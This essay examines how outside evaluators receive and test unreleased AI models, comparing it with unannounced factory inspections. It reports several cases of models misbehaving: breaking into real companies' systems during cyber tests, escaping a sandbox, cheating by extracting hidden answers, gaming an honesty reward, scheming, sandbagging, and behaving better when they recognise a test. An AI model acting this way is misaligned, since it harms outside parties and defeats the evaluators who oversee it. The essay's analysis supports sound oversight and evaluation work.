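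Matching would account for the ingredient's own side effects, which should be the same wherever the tablet is made. But a report to the FDA doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, and the number of reports depends on how many people take a product and how readily they or their doctors report problems.

Advance notice could explain such a result if it let bad Indian plants pass their inspections. The result could also arise if Indian plants cut costs more aggressively, if they were inspected less often, or if the drugs deteriorated on a longer journey. The comparison would be between two countries that differ in more than advance notice.

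The 2014 programme offers a better test. Researchers could compare drugs from the same Indian plants before and after the FDA stopped giving notice, using drugs from countries where it still gave notice as a control. If unannounced inspections improved manufacturing, reports of harm should have fallen in India relative to the other countries, perhaps after a delay while older stock sold out, and then risen again once the FDA resumed giving notice. The programme lasted only about 18 months, so the effect would have to be large to be detectable.

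## How outside evaluators receive AI models

FDA investigators can arrive at a drug plant unannounced and choose which laboratory to enter first. An outside evaluator can do neither with an unreleased AI model, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer has to agree to the test, pick a version and give the evaluator a login.

Four evaluators appear most often in public reports. METR is a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or scheme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

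METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, and METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download once their Chinese developers release them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free usage.

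### From invitation to test

The developer chooses the evaluator. Experts worry that this weakens evaluators' independence, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

The developer then supplies a *model snapshot*, or checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at one point in its development. Developers save snapshots throughout training and may continue training after sending one out, so the model evaluators test can differ from the one customers get. Sometimes the developer sends a newer snapshot a few days later.

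Developers also decide which safeguards to leave on. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Classifiers* are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block prohibited content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned the classifiers off but kept the safety training in its tests of hacking skills, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A developer can also supply a *helpful-only* version, which has had less safety training and so refuses fewer requests.

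In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it both the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Customers get a more closely guarded version, which OpenAI runs with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

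The evaluator usually works through an *API*, a connection that lets its computers send tasks to the developer's computers and receive answers. The evaluator does not hold a copy of the model, and the developer can close the connection at any time.

### Who can change or block the report

Developers usually read an evaluator's report before the public does. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, according to METR (2026). METR then approved the text that Anthropic published in its *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

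OpenAI had more control over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, which it considers reasonable, and it changed no conclusions after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A developer with a right of approval can also delay a report, because the evaluator can't publish until the developer answers.

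Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and publish their conclusions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

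According to NDTV, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can black out some details, but the evaluators can object in public. METR, in the top tier, has access much like an employee's and similar publication rights to the middle tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

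METR published its first assessment under the new terms on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and mattered, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

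A developer's legal power over a report is a poor guide to how much of the evidence reaches the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written about its own risks. The review was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, but Anthropic made no redactions and asked only for small changes, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's report, though, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal.

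### What evaluators received in 2026

Many developers and evaluators do not publish how long evaluators had access to a model. The Substack writer miclchen collected the figures available up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The table's rows on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from that list.

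The row on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from two AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which four developers gave METR access to their best internal models.

| Model | Evaluator | Version supplied | Length of access | Stated limits |
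|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research | Apollo: one snapshot on 24 January, another on 26 January | AISI: three working days. CAISI: a one-week window. Apollo: not disclosed | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| Best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | The most capable at the time, with chain of thought | Assessment window of four weeks, 16 February to 16 March | A pilot, on risks from AI agents that developers use internally |
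| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | AISI | One snapshot, then a newer one | Not disclosed | Simulated networks without defenders, and a cap on computing |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | SecureBio | Two pre-release snapshots | 2 to 9 April | Biology and biosecurity only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | METR | Final snapshot and "railfree" version | Not disclosed | Cheating by the model made the main measurement unreliable |
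| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | METR | Pre-release model, through an API | 10 business days | Five tasks, with no check of the model's alignment or of Anthropic's own risk thresholds |

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. METR had 10 business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, and AISI had about three to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

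Even with the final snapshot and plenty of access, evaluators may not get a reliable result. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, and relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

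### How much one snapshot can differ from the next

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are the best public comparison of two snapshots of the same model. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer snapshot had finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, so on this test it looked level with the April snapshot but clearly behind the newer one.

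Ten attempts each is a small sample. If the two snapshots were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance about 18 per cent of the time. But AISI also tested them on a second network, Cooling Tower, which the older snapshot never finished and the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older snapshot also had ten attempts there, a combined lead this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates" of what AI can do.

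A model's behaviour can also change during a few days of training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a snapshot from before the habit appeared. An evaluator who tested a snapshot from just before those three days would have missed the habit. Testing one from the end of them would have led the evaluator to report a fault that the released model may never have had.

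Apollo Research had an experience of that second kind in 2025, when it tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and changed the model before releasing it. Apollo's published verdict therefore applies to a model that customers never used, and the evidence that the released version behaved better came from Anthropic's own tests.

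Developers also mix snapshots in their own tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes that model's system card on *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from several versions of the model, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. If the model had started sandbagging only late in training, the signs would have appeared in only part of the sample.

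These differences can bias an evaluator's results in either direction. An older snapshot is likely to be less capable than the released model, so tests of it understate the capabilities the public will get. It may also have faults that the developer fixes before release, in which case the tests overstate the danger.

### Short access

Apollo's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of an evaluator running out of time. Apollo got its first snapshot 12 days before the launch and a newer one two days later, and it has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It did not give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. Withholding it did less harm than a hasty all-clear would have. The auditor who rated the Georgia peanut plant "superior" also had too little time, but he gave a grade anyway.

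AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, seven days before its launch, which Anthropic acknowledged was "fairly short notice". AISI then had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These are only the cases with published dates, so they don't establish a trend for the industry.

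A short test can still show that a model can do something, but it is weak evidence that the model can't. AISI limited each attempt on its networks to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. With more computing and time, AISI would probably have found that the same snapshot could do more.

Giving evaluators more time also makes it harder to give them the final version. Four more weeks with the finished model would delay the launch by four weeks, which costs the developer money. To keep its launch date, the developer has to provide an earlier snapshot, which leaves more time for the model to change before release. OpenAI gave METR its first snapshot of GPT-5 four weeks before release, which seems to be the longest documented lead among recent models.

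Some questions need a different kind of access, however long the test lasts. Developers train away bad behaviour when they find it, which might teach a model to hide its misconduct instead of stopping. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with a traditional pre-release test, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The halt to cyber tests in July 2026

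On 23 July 2026, Anthropic found test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the same day it stopped all tests of its models' hacking skills, including those by outsiders. It had begun searching its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The search covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

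In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. All these tests ran with the classifiers switched off. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

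On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had resumed external cyber evaluations, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. It had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, the tests must run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. Evaluators should check the isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They also have to tell the model what is off limits, make sure each task has a solution, and watch the runs in real time so they can stop any that go out of bounds.

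Anthropic had good reasons to halt outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and it stopped its own tests too, which suggests it was not trying to avoid scrutiny. But it described its internal pause as brief, so there were probably weeks when it could run these tests and outsiders could not. A food factory that turns away an unannounced IFS auditor loses its certificate within two working days. Outside testing of AI models rests mostly on voluntary agreements, and a developer that halts it faces no comparable penalty, whatever its reason.

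### Reasons to test early, by appointment and without safeguards

If evaluators tested only the finished model on release day, they would have the right version, but it would be too late for the developer to fix what they found. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 was useful because Anthropic still had time to change the model. Anthropic also says that testing by CAISI and AISI "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has reasons to speak well of its government partners, but its claim is consistent with what happened with Opus 4.

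Secure access takes preparation. An evaluator with an unreleased model whose safeguards are off is an attractive target for hackers, and attackers targeted METR twice in the first half of 2026. In March, they stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, they probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. Anthropic now also asks for checks before a cyber test, which adds to the preparation. A surprise cyber test is riskier than a surprise kitchen inspection because a hacking model in an unchecked sandbox could break into a real company's systems.

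Versions without safeguards can show evaluators more than the public product would. If a model refuses every request to plan a propaganda campaign, its answers reveal little about how well it could plan one. Anthropic tested this ability in a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than Claude Opus 5 and fell just short of Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026). That result is the relevant one if someone steals the model or gets around its refusals.

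A version of the model without safeguards would be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get the model to do, and testing it alone can't show how well the safeguards work. To measure that, an evaluator needs versions with and without safeguards, as METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Has a developer picked a snapshot to mislead an evaluator?

It is well documented that developers choose the version, the dates and the evaluator, that the tested version can differ from the released one, and that evaluators often have too little time. This raises the suspicion that developers use these choices to make their models look safer than they are, like the clothing suppliers that showed auditors a showcase factory. But there appears to be no public evidence that any developer has chosen a version to mislead METR, AISI, Apollo or CAISI.

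In most published cases, evaluators received a model that looked worse or more dangerous than the released one. The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot made the model look worse than the version Anthropic released, and Anthropic itself published Apollo's verdict. Developers that supply versions without safeguards also give evaluators a more dangerous model than the one they release. The first Mythos Preview snapshot made the model look less capable, but AISI then received the stronger one and published the higher score.

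The closest known case involved the public rather than an outside evaluator. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it ranked near the top. The version Meta released was different and ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", which partly disclosed the difference, but LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters.

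Llama 4 is evidence that a developer will sometimes submit a specially prepared version of a model to a leaderboard when a good score is worth having. This was discovered because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the one on the leaderboard. An evaluator who has seen only one snapshot before release has nothing to compare it with, so the lack of known cases in pre-release testing is only weak reassurance. AISI was able to report a difference between two snapshots of Mythos Preview only because it had tested both.

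## Testing AI models without the developer choosing the date or the version

If an evaluator wants to compare snapshots, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, without depending on the developer's goodwill, the developer can't choose when a test happens or which version it covers. Ideally, the developer also wouldn't know that a test was under way.

Controlling which version is tested probably matters more than keeping the date secret. A developer with a day's warning can't retrain a large model, but it could tighten the classifiers, rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or connect the evaluator to a different snapshot. Switching snapshots is easier for a developer than switching sites is for a clothing supplier, which needs a second factory to deceive an auditor.

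### Ordinary accounts, before and after a change

In the simplest design, the evaluator opens an account like any other customer and runs tests whenever it likes. The evaluator needs no permission, the developer has no reason to prepare, and the tests cover the product that people actually use, including its safeguards. If the evaluator repeats the tests at random times after release, it can also detect later changes, such as a weaker classifier or a new snapshot under the old name.

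An evaluator with an ordinary account can test only released models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were internal to OpenAI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so no customer could have tested them. The safeguards on a public product also hide what the model could do without them, and the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for also looking inside the model to learn why it behaves as it does.

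The developer may also spot the tester. Published test questions are easy to recognise, and so is a sudden burst of similar requests from one account. Evaluators can write new questions and spread them over several accounts. But a test of hacking skills looks much like an attempt at hacking, so the developer may close the accounts. Evaluators would need developers to promise, or a law to guarantee, that they won't be banned for testing in good faith.

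Repeat tests are expensive unless they only need to detect large changes. AISI measured success rates of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 for the two Mythos Preview snapshots. If those were the true rates, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each snapshot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 4 billion tokens per snapshot.

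A cheaper check is to send the same few hundred short questions every week and compare how often each answer comes up. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become more dangerous. The evaluator also has to keep its own set-up the same because, as OpenAI points out, performance depends on both the model and the software around it.

A public authority can demand more access than a customer can. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able, under the EU's AI Act, to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts. It can do this when a developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate the most serious risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The request must give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer gets some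 warning, but the Commission chooses the model and when to make the request. It could also test the public product through ordinary accounts first and check whether the model's behaviour changes after the request.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Anthropic backed the bill, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* in The Decoder. If the auditors come at about the same time each year, developers will be able to prepare for them much as American nursing homes can, unless the audit relies mainly on records that nobody can change afterwards.

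### Every snapshot, or a random few

Evaluators could also have standing access to every snapshot that a developer saves, so that they, rather than the developer, choose which to test and when. Some evaluators already get more than one snapshot. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

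The best way to choose which snapshots to test depends on what the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a developer saves one snapshot a day for 60 days, and a bad habit shows up in three consecutive snapshots before the developer removes it. The habit that Anthropic removed from Mythos Preview by discarding three days of training was roughly of this kind.

| Snapshots tested, out of 60 | Chance of catching the habit, random choice | Chance of catching it, evenly spaced |
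|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 43% | about 50% |
| 20 | 71% | 100% |

Testing snapshots at even intervals works better for a fault that nobody is trying to hide. This fits the theory that periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly needs information. A developer with something to hide could exploit a known schedule by preparing a clean version for each test. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the snapshots after training has finished, as the PCAOB picks from audits that a firm has already completed. The developer can no longer change how training went, though it could still tamper with the archive.

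Testing 20 snapshots thoroughly is unrealistic. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and at that rate a single team would need 200 days. An evaluator would have to run short automated tests on many snapshots and study a few in depth. Choosing snapshots after training also leaves less time before the launch, so it works better for checking the developer's account of training than for getting faults fixed.

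### Proof that the versions match

Cryptography can easily protect the archive. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the developer gives the evaluator each snapshot's fingerprint on the day it saves the snapshot, the evaluator can later check that nobody has replaced it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, so sharing it exposes no trade secrets.

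Fingerprints can also show that the released model is the one the evaluator tested, but only if the evaluator knows which file is answering customers' questions. Some chips can show this by signing a statement of the software and model they have loaded. The evaluator can check the signature with the chip's maker, but still has to trust the hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes that need by showing mathematically that an answer came from the model with a given fingerprint, without revealing the model. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so it is impractical for large models in everyday use.

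A mismatch does not necessarily mean deception, because developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect behaviour. A match can also mislead, because the classifiers and standing instructions are not part of the model file. The developer would have to fingerprint those too, each time it changed them.

These measures would stop a developer from showing evaluators one model and customers another, the AI version of a showcase factory. They don't make a test a surprise, and they can't establish that the tested model was safe.

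### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more ambitious arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators (Amodei, 2026). They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Ongoing access would mean the developer doesn't set the date of a test, and access to training would give it much less say over which version is tested.

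Amodei compared these *embedded evaluators* to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the practical terms in his essay, including desks, entry badges, company laptops and direct access to employees. Evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could black out sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

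OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

An evaluator who is always on site doesn't need to arrive by surprise, because a warning from the gate, like those at Upper Big Branch, is no use when the inspector is already inside. If developers behave better when observed, as American hospital staff seem to, permanent evaluators might also improve conduct in ordinary weeks.

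Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise. In October, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Of the arrangements announced so far, this one comes closest to letting evaluators choose what to look at and when.

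OpenAI followed more cautiously. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before findings were published. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

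The main terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and developer | Time inside | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing since October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
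| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Not disclosed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not disclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | "A handful" of models and selected internal tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
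| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

(*Reinforcement learning* is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.)

OpenAI's programme gives outsiders a much closer look than an API does, but OpenAI keeps most of the control over the sample. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR has the most freedom of the four in one respect, because although OpenAI picked the training run, METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample the relevant checkpoints.

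Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A developer that knows its refusals will become public has a reason to refuse less, though Transluce will still lack the evidence OpenAI withholds.

A developer that chooses which employees an evaluator meets is also selecting the sample, like a factory that sends workers with grievances away on the day of an audit. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's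 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking up, much as miners at Upper Big Branch were afraid to call the hotline.

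In thezvi's view, the biggest gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the first job on Amodei's list. He still welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

Even the Anthropic team may be too small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the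 agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

A team with access to everything but time to read only a fraction of it still has to sample. Its advantage over a visitor is that it can choose the sample late and without explaining why.

### What the accord and the proposed standards require

On 29 September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That phrase doesn't specify when the auditor comes or which models it examines, which leaves companies room to interpret it. OpenAI, for example, presents the pilots in its programme, which have agreed scopes, as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens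 AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Evaluators have been writing their own standards. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. It also proposed that outside researchers ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for evaluators. These proposals mostly concern what evaluators can see and say. The paper on embedded assessments deals with notice more directly, listing unannounced random spot checks among its options for timing.

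In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing. A legal duty to host evaluators would matter most for timing, because a company that is free to remove them could do so just before an awkward test.

### When the model recognises the test

All these designs keep information from the developer's staff, but a model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. It can do this without a tip-off if the test looks artificial. For example, a fictional company may have an implausible name, or the task may offer an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. Apollo Research uses the term *evaluation awareness* for the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt. A model that has this ability and can also deceive "could appear benign during evaluations", in Apollo's words, and act differently once people use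 it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that such recognition rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental run of training meant to stop models from scheming. They warned that a model's awareness of its situation can suppress visible scheming without changing its underlying aims, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. One run doesn't establish a rate for models in general.

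Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, the evaluator measures a rate of 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate is 7.9 per cent, which is still close enough to be useful. If it recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate is 1 per cent, which is badly misleading even if the evaluator chose both the date and the snapshot.

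An evaluator who can read the model's chain of thought can exclude the runs in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This doesn't work if the model recognises the test without writing that down, and OpenAI and Apollo warned that some kinds of training could make the chain of thought less revealing.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they acted as research assistants at an AI company. The study also examined whether the models could tell tests from real use when asked, and whether they tended to do so without being asked. AISI could read the full chain of thought of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5, so it had less evidence about what GPT-5 suspected.

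The most direct way to prevent a model from behaving better for evaluators is to examine work it did outside any test, though more realistic tests also help. One of Apollo's aims at OpenAI is to find out whether models have tried to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. The records of that work already exist, so the model can't change its behaviour for the evaluator. An embedded team can read these records, which aren't available through an ordinary account. For released models, the records belong to customers, and Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data. Evaluators can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test, which is one reason Apollo wants deeper access than an API gives.

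### Security, cost and trade secrets

Developers' strongest objection to unannounced testing is security. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have attacked real companies during tests run by Irregular. OpenAI reports that a misconfigured environment gave its model internet access, and the model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

A developer and an evaluator could do the safety checks in advance. They could inspect the sandbox together every few months, agree on what is off limits, and let the evaluator start its runs at any time before the next check. If the evaluator works on the developer's own premises and devices, as Transluce will, the developer doesn't have to make the model reachable from outside. Outsiders can also find security holes. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and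 security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Unannounced inspections can also cost more, as the FDA found when it sent two investigators instead of one to those it carried out abroad. In AI, the bigger burdens are evaluators' time and any delay to a launch. Standing access does not ease the shortage of evaluators, but it should reduce the delay, because evaluators can start before the final version is ready and then test only what has changed.

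Evaluators also need funding. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded work, and the two run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. In the factory audits, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, which supports the group's concern. Transluce, like METR, takes no payment from OpenAI for its work, though it uses computing that OpenAI pays for.

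Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the facts a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, may be the ones that matter for judging risk. Redactions are the usual compromise, though Transluce will still give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR has published its approach to protecting confidential information.

Secrecy is a reason to control what an evaluator publishes, and sometimes what it sees, but it isn't much of a reason to control the date of the test. An evaluator who learns how a model was trained learns the same thing whether or not the developer chose the date. OpenAI's wish for time to fix faults before the public hears of them isn't much of a reason either, because that time comes between the finding and the report, so the developer can have it without any warning of the test.
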